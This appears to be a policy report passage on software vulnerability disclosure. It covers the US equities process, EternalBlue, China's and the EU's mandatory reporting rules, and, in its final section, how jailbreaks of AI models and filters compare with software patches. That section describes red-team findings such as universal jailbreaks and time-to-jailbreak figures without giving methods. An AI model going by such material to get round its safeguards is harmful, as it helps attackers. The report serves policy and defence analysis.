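The criteria expand on Daniel's nine questions. For defence, the board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, whether hostile groups are likely to find or acquire the flaw, and whether the maker would fix it. It also considers whether enough people would install the patch to outweigh what attackers would learn from it. Studies of attack data give some support to this concern, since publicity tends to make attacks come sooner. For intelligence and policing, the board considers how useful the flaw is, whether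 another method would work, and whether disclosure would expose agents or techniques. It also weighs the possible damage to relations with industry and other countries if it came out that the government had known.

The charter doesn't set a weight for each criterion, and the evidence for some of them is poor. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from many flaws. It may know how many direct customers run a piece of code, but other companies also build that code into medical devices and banking machines. The government's review board is unlikely to know more than the software's maker, and it can't ask the maker without revealing the flaw.

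### EternalBlue

The best-known flaw that the government kept secret was in the system Windows computers use to share files and printers. EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for exploiting it, let an attacker take over another machine across a network without the user clicking on anything. Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in The Washington Post in May 2017 that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years. Their sources were mostly unnamed former officials, one of whom compared using the tool to "fishing with dynamite". Some of those officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret.

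| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| By early 2012 | The NSA is using EternalBlue |
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers start publishing stolen NSA tools |
| January 2017 | The Shadow Brokers offer a set of Windows tools for sale |
| Early 2017 | The NSA, having learned of the theft, warns Microsoft |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch for the versions of Windows it still supports |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
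| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locks files and demands payment, uses EternalBlue to spread around the world |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya, a more destructive program, also spreads with the help of EternalBlue |

WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

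The NSA's warning did some good, because users had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry. Without the warning, the Shadow Brokers would have published a working tool for a flaw that had no patch. But the NSA gave it only after the tool was stolen. For five years, everyone who ran Windows was exposed to a risk they didn't know about so that the NSA could gather intelligence they can't assess.

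EternalBlue proves that an agency can lose control of a flaw it has kept, and that the damage can then fall on its own citizens and allies. It doesn't prove that governments should never keep flaws, though it is often cited as proof of that. Leaks deserve as much attention as rediscovery, but while one of Daniel's nine questions in 2014 was how likely somebody else was to discover a flaw, none was about how likely it was to be stolen from the agency. The charter refers more broadly to hostile groups that might "acquire" a flaw.

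The case is weaker evidence about what would have happened if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012. Five more years of updates and new computers would have left far fewer machines open to attack. Some would still have been vulnerable, though, because many of WannaCry's victims had not installed an available patch. Microsoft had also stopped giving ordinary users updates for Windows XP, and released an emergency patch for it only after the attack began. Slow patching can cause a disaster without any government secrecy. In late 2008 the Conficker worm began spreading through another Windows flaw a month after Microsoft had patched it, and infected millions of computers.

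We also can't tell from EternalBlue whether the VEP works. The NSA started using the tool when agencies were mostly ignoring the process, and no public document shows whether the board ever considered EternalBlue.

Others can learn to exploit a retained flaw without stealing any files. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group it calls Buckeye, which others have linked to China, had used a version of an NSA tool in March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tool after watching the NSA use it. If so, an agency risks showing its target how to exploit a secret flaw each time it uses one.

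### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

Keeping a flaw secret does the public little harm if nobody else is ever likely to find it and the agency can prevent leaks. But if other people will probably find it within months, the agency is leaving its own country open to attack for a short-lived advantage. Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure how likely others are to find the same flaw and got quite different answers.

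*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 working zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private group of researchers. According to Zero Day, a seller had made them available to the US government. Ablon and Bogart checked whether anyone had since published each flaw, and found that the flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. In a typical year, outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of those still secret.

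In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. They searched the makers' records for flaws that different people had reported separately, and estimated that someone else finds between 15 and 20 percent of flaws within a year of their first discovery. At that rate, other people would find 15 to 20 of the flaws in a stockpile of 100 within a year, compared with about six at RAND's rate.

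Much of the gap comes from the researchers counting different kinds of flaws. RAND studied flaws held by specialists who had strong reasons to search where others weren't looking, and who kept only the flaws they could turn into a working attack. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied popular products whose code is largely open and whose makers often pay for reports of flaws. Hundreds of people search that code with similar tools, so they often find the same flaws.

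The two studies also have different limitations. RAND could detect a second discovery only if the flaw became public. If a Russian agency had found a flaw and kept it secret, RAND would not have counted that discovery, so 5.7 percent is a minimum. In the browser and phone data, the maker usually fixes a flaw soon after the first report, so the data leave out people who would have found it later. On the other hand, two reports close together may not be independent if both people were following the same hint.

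The RAND exploits are probably the closer match to a government's stockpile, because agencies buy and keep exploits like these. But 5.7 percent is an average over very different flaws. A quarter of RAND's lasted less than about a year and a half, another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, and Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that reliably predicted how long a flaw would last. This makes the VEP board's task harder, because it has to judge this likelihood for one flaw at a time.

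Herr, Schneier and Morris also suggested that rediscovered NSA flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. That figure depends on a guess about the size of the NSA's stockpile, so it deserves much less confidence than their main estimate.

### Criticisms and replies

Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, who had both worked on cybersecurity at the National Security Council, proposed the longest list of reforms in their 2016 paper, *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure*. They supported the basic idea of the VEP but thought it too informal and too secret for the public to trust. The 2017 charter adopted some of their proposals, including public criteria and regular review of retained flaws.

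Congress has made only the reporting requirements of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process binding, so an administration can rewrite the rest whenever it likes. In May 2017, days after the WannaCry attack, a group of senators and representatives introduced a bill that would have written the review board into statute, but it never passed. Defenders of the current arrangement say that officials need to adjust classified procedures quickly, and that a statute would fix time limits and membership that might soon be out of date. Schwartz and Knake asked only for an executive order, which a later president could revoke. An administration that changes the policy must now tell the congressional intelligence committees, though their members may not be able to discuss the change in public.

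The NSA's role as secretariat is harder to defend. The agency has a large interest in keeping flaws secret, yet it receives the submissions, notifies the other agencies and keeps the records. Schwartz and Knake wanted to move the job to the Department of Homeland Security. Defenders of the current arrangement usually reply that the NSA finds many of the flaws, already has staff with the necessary clearances, and gets no extra vote as secretariat. It also has a defensive mission. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a severe flaw in how Windows 10 checks digital certificates, and for the first time allowed the company to credit it publicly. But the NSA's willingness to disclose some valuable flaws doesn't justify putting the agency with the most to lose from disclosure in charge of the office, when another agency could hire people with the same clearances.

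Agencies can withhold flaws from the board if they bought them under a confidentiality agreement or received them from a foreign government on similar terms. Mozilla's *VEP History* (2017) reports that in March 2016 the FBI hired a security firm to open an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. The FBI then said it couldn't submit the method for review because it had bought the use of the method without the technical details. Apple, which would have had to write the fix, did not learn what the flaw was.

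Schwartz and Knake proposed banning such agreements. The objection is that sellers who want other customers would refuse to deal with the government or charge far more, and that foreign partners would stop sharing. Agencies must also report each exempt flaw to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have left out. These reports help the board see whether an agency is overusing the exemption, but they don't protect users of the product. The exemption also gives an agency that wants to avoid review a reason to buy flaws rather than look for them itself.

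The government also reports little to the public about these decisions. For years officials said only that it disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviewed. Without totals, that percentage is almost meaningless, because an agency could disclose hundreds of minor flaws and keep secret the few that let it into every phone. Schwartz and Knake argued that the government could, without revealing how it finds flaws, publish how many it finds, how many it discloses and how long it keeps the rest.

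The first count of disclosed flaws appeared in early 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden published the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were cases from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The law also calls for the number of disclosed flaws that have since been patched, but the appendix omits it because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

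About a quarter of the disclosures were therefore flaws that the government had previously decided to keep, which suggests the annual review has some effect. But the appendix leaves out how long the government had kept those ten, what changed its mind and how many flaws it kept in 2023, so nobody outside can calculate a disclosure rate. The 2023 count appears to be the only one made public, though the requirement goes back to 2018. An aide to Wyden told Zero Day that the public also can't tell how often agencies that hack outvote agencies that defend. The government replies that detailed figures would help adversaries estimate its capabilities. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details of individual flaws secret, but a much weaker one against publishing the number of flaws that have patches, which would mostly require checking.

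### The case against disclosing more

Dave Aitel, formerly of the NSA, and Matt Tait, formerly of its British counterpart GCHQ, criticized the VEP from the opposite direction in *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* (2016), arguing that it damaged intelligence work for little gain in security. In their view, Daniel was wrong to suggest that an agency might use a flaw briefly and then disclose it, because agencies spend a long time building and testing reliable tools and may depend on them for years. Disclosure can also expose past operations. Once a maker describes a flaw, a foreign government can search its old records for signs that someone used it, and may then identify the other tools and targets involved.

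They also doubted that disclosure makes the public much safer, because large programs contain so many flaws that removing one barely slows a capable attacker, who probably knows of others. Project Zero has used similar reasoning to play down the harm from publishing unpatched flaws, although it reaches the opposite conclusion about whether to disclose them.

Aitel ran a company that sold attack tools for security testing, so he had a professional interest in the subject. Still, the argument about past operations is strong, and critics of the VEP rarely answer it. RAND's low rediscovery rate, published the following year, supports the claim that different groups tend to hold different flaws. The argument about abundance is weaker for a flaw like EternalBlue. Few flaws let an attacker spread automatically through most of the world's office networks, and closing that one in 2012 would have removed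 a danger that other flaws could not easily have replaced. Aitel and Tait have a good case for keeping many ordinary flaws, but it is weakest for the ones that could do the most harm.

### The British version

The United Kingdom published its own equities process in November 2018. GCHQ runs it, and the default is to disclose, as in the United States. Technical experts consider each flaw first. Harder cases go to a board, and then to a committee chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre is GCHQ's defensive arm, so someone whose job is to protect British networks leads the committee's discussions. Officials review each decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year.

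The British process involves fewer departments than the American one and leaves more of the decision to the intelligence agency, GCHQ. However, an independent senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, oversees how GCHQ applies the process, whereas no one outside the US executive branch routinely checks the VEP's decisions.

### Pressure for change since 2025

The second Trump administration took office promising more offensive hacking, which would increase the demand for secret flaws. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who estimated in 2016 that the NSA kept dozens of zero-days, told Zero Day that he could imagine the default changing to "keep unless there is a reason to disclose." The administration could make that change without new legislation but has not announced it.

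The US government has given the NSA a role in Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the executive order of 2 June 2026 behind Gold Eagle told the Treasury to work with the NSA and other agencies. A company that reports an unpatched flaw will want to know whether the NSA can exploit it before a fix is released, and a clear public rule against that would probably bring in more reports.

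AI is also increasing the number of flaws the board might have to consider. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the coming surge of AI-discovered flaws requires changes to the VEP, and the security company Rapid7 has also called for an update. The rediscovery estimates from 2017 describe people searching by hand or with much simpler tools. If any well-funded group can run a similar model over the same code, more groups will find the same flaws, and a flaw that once stayed secret for seven years may stay secret for only months, which strengthens the case for disclosure. But the board was built for dozens of cases a year. It meets monthly and can spend three weeks on a contested flaw before voting. If agencies start finding thousands of flaws, they will need a rule for disclosing most of them without a meeting, and software makers will need enough programmers to fix the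 flaws reported to them.

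## What happens when the law requires early reports of software flaws to the state?

The US equities process deals mainly with flaws that government agencies find or buy. China and the European Union require companies to report flaws, sometimes before a fix exists. Since September 2021, companies that sell software or hardware in China have had two days to tell the industry ministry about any flaw they learn of in their products. Since September 2026, companies selling in the EU have had 24 hours to warn the authorities, but only about flaws that attackers are already using. The Chinese rule has probably given the country's spies early access to unpatched flaws, although no public evidence shows a particular report passing from a company to a hacking team. The European rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

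### China's two-day rule

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the internet regulator and the police ministry issued the Chinese rule in July 2021. Its official purpose is defensive. According to Mok's (2021) summary in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, makers must report flaws so that they patch them promptly and help users take precautions. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still describes the two-day reporting duty as in force.

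*Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describes each group's duties. A maker must check the flaw, fix it "in a timely manner", report it to MIIT within two days and tell affected customers. A maker that refuses to correct a breach faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $8,000 to $80,000 at the time).

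Researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they must assess the need with the maker and report it to MIIT and the police ministry, which then control publication. They may not release attack tools or exaggerate a danger, and during major national events they need police permission to publish any flaw. They may not give details of an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

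Much of this resembles ordinary coordinated disclosure. The big difference is that a Chinese researcher, unlike Project Zero, can't set a publication deadline. A slow maker in China faces pressure from the ministry instead, and the ministry has not said how many days "timely" means.

### Alibaba and Log4Shell

In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to log their activity. The flaw, soon known as Log4Shell, let attackers take over servers remotely. On 24 November he reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j. The flaw became public on 9 December, and Apache released a fix at about the same time.

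Chen had reported the flaw to the right people by the customs of software security. But later that month, Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner in its platform for sharing reports of threats and flaws, because the company had not told the ministry promptly. The suspension was reportedly for six months.

It isn't clear that Alibaba broke the rule. It was allowed to tell Apache, since the ban on sharing flaws abroad exempts the software's maker. Duan and Xie describe the two-day duty as one for makers, and Alibaba didn't make Log4j. However, it almost certainly used Log4j in services that it sold, and Chambers says that network operators must also report within two days. *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council study (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), cites the case as a sign that finders must report flaws in other companies' code too. MIIT may instead have been enforcing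 the terms of its partnership, because suspension isn't among the penalties that Duan and Xie list for makers.

Whatever the legal basis, other Chinese companies now had a reason to tell the ministry quickly about any flaws they found. If Alibaba had reported Log4Shell to MIIT within two days, the ministry would have known about it by 26 November, almost two weeks before most of the world's defenders. Although MIIT couldn't have written the fix, it could have helped Chinese networks prepare or passed the flaw to people who would exploit it.

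### Where the Chinese reports go

Cary and Del Rosso traced where the reports go, using the text of the rule, official websites and membership lists. The rule requires MIIT to share reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs its own database of flaws and gives partner organisations access to it. One partner is the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. Another is Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that Cary and Del Rosso connect to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer.

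A spy agency is a documented partner in a database that receives the mandatory reports. Cary and Del Rosso couldn't determine how much detail each partner gets or how soon, partly because only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can access MIIT's platform, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time.

The Ministry of State Security also runs a separate database that doesn't depend on the 2021 rule. It had 151 partner companies in 2023, each required to supply a quota of flaws. From these quotas, Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the companies must provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. They write that the ministry "almost certainly" evaluates these flaws for offensive use. The totals are based on the membership terms, not a count of what the companies sent.

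The evidence that China attacks people with flaws reported under the rule is more indirect:

- In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found statistical signs that the spy agency's database delayed publishing severe flaws while hackers used them. This shows a precedent, but it happened four years before the rule.
- In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days and called the rule a likely cause. It had less than a year of data, and researchers were detecting more zero-days worldwide at the time.
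- Recorded Future (2023) observed Chinese state groups sharing attack tools, and thought that China's policy on software flaws was likely part of the explanation.

Some accounts leave out the uncertainty. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter by a commission that advises the US Congress, states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* reported that the Atlantic Council study made clear that state hackers receive the information, a firmer claim than Cary and Del Rosso made. Offensive use is still the most likely explanation, given the agency's access and history. The NSA kept EternalBlue for five years without a law requiring companies to hand over flaws, so it would be surprising if Chinese spies ignored a steady supply of them.

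Some evidence about repairs also weakens the official justification for the law. CNCERT/CC's database of flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations, published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso infer that MIIT was not telling the makers of these systems about flaws, because if it had, the makers would have released patches and the database would then have published the flaws. One foreign company told them that it reported its own flaws to the ministry, heard nothing about flaws that others had found in its products, and received far fewer reports from China than before. This account comes from a single anonymous company, and the drop in publications could also mean that researchers had stopped submitting flaws.

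The rule may still help Chinese defenders. MIIT has a team that helps mobile app makers fix flaws. If security companies can read the ministry's reports, they can update their products to detect attacks on a flaw before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso couldn't confirm that the companies have this access, but thought it would be a significant advantage over the American system. They still advised the United States against demanding copies of the reports, because its government doesn't defend private networks and software makers usually patch flaws within days.

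### The European duty to report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that contain software, from baby monitors to operating systems. Its reporting duty began as scheduled on 11 September 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the online reporting platform the same day (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

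A maker must report severe security incidents and "actively exploited" flaws. Under the legal definition, reproduced by the European Commission (2026), a flaw is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Suppose a router company with its head office in Dublin learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 5 October that criminals are using a flaw in one of its routers.

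1. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, it sends an early warning to Ireland's national incident response team. ENISA receives it at the same moment.
2. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, it sends a fuller notification with an initial assessment.
3. If it releases a patch on 20 October, it sends a final report by 3 November, 14 days later.

The Irish team forwards the reports to its counterparts in every other EU country where the router is on sale. If the company files with the wrong national team, its report may be invalid, and the company would then have to file again.

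The deadline for the final report depends on the patch, so it never arrives for a company that doesn't produce one. A separate part of the Act will require makers to fix flaws without delay, but the main product rules don't apply until December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). For the first 15 months of reporting, a company must therefore report an exploited flaw but has no duty under the Act to fix it.

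No figures from the first months appear to be public on how many reports arrived or whether makers fixed flaws sooner. Markovic describes a basic first version of the platform that works only in English, requires companies to type each report into a web form, and doesn't yet accept voluntary reports.

### The experts' letter and what changed

In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, 56 experts asked it to drop or rewrite the reporting duty. EFF joined them, and the group included people from Google, Trend Micro and Citizen Lab. R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) warned that dozens of government agencies would share a live list of unpatched flaws. Such a list would attract thieves, and the experts noted that flaws had already leaked from some of the world's best-protected organisations. Agencies might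 also use the list for spying, which the draft did not forbid. Makers might become less willing to receive reports from researchers, and researchers less willing to send them, if every report could trigger a round of government notifications.

The experts wanted makers to report only after a fix was public, but the EU kept the 24-hour deadline. The experts had more success in protecting researchers. The final definition covers only malicious exploitation, so a researcher who breaks into her own router to demonstrate a flaw doesn't trigger the deadline.

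In the final law, the European Union's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024) also requires strict security and need-to-know sharing for flaws that have no fix. The national team that first receives a report can delay passing it to the others, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) defines when. The team may wait if the maker expects to have a fix or other protection ready within 72 hours, if the report contains enough information to build an attack, or if a partial version would let the other teams protect their countries. It may also hold a report back from a team that has recently been hacked or that relies on outdated software. Each delay must end once the reason for it has gone.

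These rules address the worry about leaks fairly well, though the team that first receives a report can share it immediately even if the maker asks it to wait. Even during a delay, ENISA normally gets the full report. In rare cases, such as when attackers have used a flaw in only one country, it gets an outline and can recommend wider sharing but can't order it. A delay therefore means fewer governments know about an unpatched flaw, but at least one always does.

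Worried about spying, the experts asked for an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack, but Article 16 doesn't contain one.

### What makes early reporting safer

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any flaw that a maker learns of in its product | A flaw that attackers are already using, or a severe incident |
| First recipient | The industry ministry | A national incident response team and ENISA |
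| Later recipients | The police ministry and CNCERT/CC, whose partners include a spy agency's office | Response teams where the product is on sale, and market regulators as needed |
| Permitted uses | No ban on intelligence use among the duties that Duan and Xie list | Need-to-know sharing of unpatched flaws, but no ban on intelligence use in Article 16 |
| Effect on the fix | Makers must fix promptly, but researchers can't publish to press them, and some makers may not hear of flaws | Unknown so far; researchers can still set deadlines |

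The trigger probably matters most. When criminals are already using a flaw, a report gives away less because the flaw is no longer fully secret. The flaw is also less valuable to a spy agency, since the maker and its customers are likely to notice the attacks and close it. China's rule requires reports of flaws that perhaps nobody else knows about, which are the most valuable ones to keep or steal. But the European trigger, like California's law on AI incidents, applies mostly after something has gone wrong, so governments get no time to prepare before the first attack.

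A ban on using reported flaws for attacks would help, and it would not hinder defenders. But it would be hard to enforce, because an agency could claim to have found the flaw itself and few outsiders could prove otherwise. Limiting what the report contains is more dependable. A response team can tell hospitals to disconnect a certain router without knowing how to break into it. Europe's staged reports and partial sharing make such limits possible, at least for a while.

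The government body that receives a report should also have to pass what it learns to whoever can fix the flaw. This hardly matters when the maker files the report, because the maker already knows, but the industrial flaws in China suggest that it matters a great deal when a researcher or customer goes to the government first. If the government then withholds the report, somebody else needs to be free to publish. A researcher in Europe can still tell the maker and publish on a set date, whatever the authorities do with their copy.

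## How does a dangerous model capability differ from a software flaw?

A software flaw is usually a mistake that the software's maker can fix. A dangerous capability is often a skill that the developer intended the model to have and that honest customers pay for. The developer can limit who uses the skill but can seldom remove it, and other developers' models may soon have it too. Disclosure practices from software security therefore work fairly well for jailbreaks but much less well for the capabilities they expose.

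### What there is to fix

Suppose an office router lets in anyone who types a password longer than 200 characters. Nobody wants it to do that. The maker adds a missing check, customers install the update, and the router still does everything they bought it for.

Suppose a model can read the router's code and notice the missing check. The maker would want to use it to find flaws before selling its next router, and a criminal would want to use it to find flaws to exploit. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into four groups by how dangerous they are likely to be. It tries to block ransomware and sabotage completely, and to allow debugging and patching. Between these are two "dual use" groups. The riskier one includes breaking into systems and writing exploits, which security firms do every day for clients who hire them to. Anthropic says the honest and harmful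 cases differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission, but a filter that checks only the request can't reliably determine either.

A developer could try to train the skill out, but a model that can't find flaws can't help anyone fix them. That leaves four main responses, and each has a cost that a patch normally doesn't:

- **Filter requests and answers.** This also stops some honest work. After outside researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new filter also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging.
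- **Restrict access.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with identical weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards. The dangerous skill is still there, and the public's safety depends on the vetting and the filters.
- **Withdraw the model.** Customers then lose everything else it does.
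- **Prepare the people at risk.** IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from a think tank, recommends paying for searches for flaws in open-source software and supporting automated defence. This works whichever model an attacker uses, but it is slow, and the developer can't do most of it.

### Why a filter is weaker than a patch

A good patch fixes a software flaw permanently, whereas a filter has to recognise a dangerous request however someone phrases it. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't establish how hard the remaining gaps are to find, which matters more in practice.

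How hard it is to jailbreak a model varies a lot. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that every frontier model could still be jailbroken, but that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

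Attackers also improve. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in January 2026 testers spent more than 1,700 hours on one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI developed a stronger attack method in February, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The models and teams differed, so the numbers don't measure how far defenders fell behind, but they do suggest that a filter that works now may soon fail.

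When a developer runs a model on its own servers, a new filter protects everyone at once, which is an advantage over patches that users must install themselves. Before WannaCry, for example, some hospitals hadn't installed the Windows update. Anthropic had its new filter ready within 18 days of the government's order against Fable 5. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both may be right, since a developer can sometimes block a known technique quickly even if making the model robust takes longer.

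### Other models and released weights

Two people find the same software flaw only if both look at the same code. A dangerous capability can spread without anyone looking for it, because a developer may get it as a by-product of making a model good enough at programming.

After the Fable 5 report, Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Several, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one working attack demonstration. Anthropic had a lot to gain from this result, but anyone with access to those models and the report could repeat the test. However, the result covers only what the report contained. Anthropic said at the time that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so some of its abilities were still rare.

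Dangerous capabilities are unlikely to stay rare for long. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were catching up in cyber capability. There is little evidence on how many months a leading model stays ahead, but an embargo on one developer's finding doesn't slow other developers.

A developer can't take back model weights once it has released them. Users run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't add a filter or see what they ask. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Software makers can't recall old copies either, but most people still running them are potential victims, who have a reason to install the update. Someone who downloaded a model to plan an attack has good reason to keep the old version.

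### Shevlane and Dafoe's warning

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the gradual release that followed "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a term from software security. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of the model to show that holding it back was futile. One of them also made a comparison with software security, complaining that researchers in that field often delay publication by only about a month.

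Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that this borrowing brought in conclusions that might be true only of software. They asked whether publishing knowledge helps attackers more than it helps defenders, and named the factors that determine the answer.

How much publication helps attackers depends on two factors. The first is whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other. The second is whether they can use it, which depends on how well they understand it, how much else they need, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The same factors apply to defenders, as do three others: how many people will work on a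 solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Software flaws do well on this test. Makers can often write a patch that removes the flaw within weeks and deliver it through automatic updates. Physical locks do badly. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and the only complete remedy was to replace each building's master-key system. Nuclear weapons do worse still, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help people protect themselves from a nuclear attack.

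Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to have more in common with the locks. They thought people would misuse it mainly by exploiting social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and nobody can patch the habit of trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

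They were writing about papers, code and trained models, not about test results, and AI has changed a great deal since. Four of their factors come out like this today:

| Factor | Software flaw | Dangerous capability in a current model |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because there are always more flaws to find | Often, from another model or with a jailbreak of their own |
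| Can they use it? | It depends on their skill, unless someone publishes ready-made code | More easily, because the model does some of the skilled work |
| Is there a good solution? | Usually a patch | A filter, which some people will get past |
| Is the solution easy to spread? | Usually, through updates | Yes on the developer's own servers, no for released weights |

Their prediction about social habits now looks too narrow. Much of the current worry is about hacking, where models often find ordinary software flaws. The software's maker can patch these flaws, so the old custom of telling the maker first still works for them, even when it doesn't work for the model that found them.

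Shevlane and Dafoe's concern about disclosure applies more to biology than to software. They pointed out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so publicizing a new way to make one may do little for defenders. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

The second row of the table makes their warning stronger than it was in 2020, when an attacker had to understand a research paper to use it. A jailbreak for a public model can be text that anyone can paste, and the model supplies much of the knowledge the attacker lacks, so the Goldilocks zone includes people with very little skill. Saying that a capability exists without giving a method helps them much less, so the case against publishing applies mostly to the technique.

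### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A flaw in a router's software is either there or it isn't, but the danger of a model's help depends on its uplift, meaning how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. Uplift differs from one attacker to another, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to state which tools, skills and resources they assume each kind of attacker has, from novices to the most capable hacking groups.

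In July 2026, after a disputed jailbreak led to the shutdown of Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are. It worked on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each step were fivefold, a level 4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a level 1.

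The grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is Anthropic's term for uplift. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if only an expert could pick out the good answers from the bad.
- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
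- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted tester is keeping confidential, scores zero.

The grader adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level, unless the capability gain is zero, in which case the level is 0. Without that exception, a well-known and easy trick could score points on the other three axes even if it produced only textbook material. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated 4, while a harmless example of a database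 attack, of the kind found in common tutorials, is rated 0.

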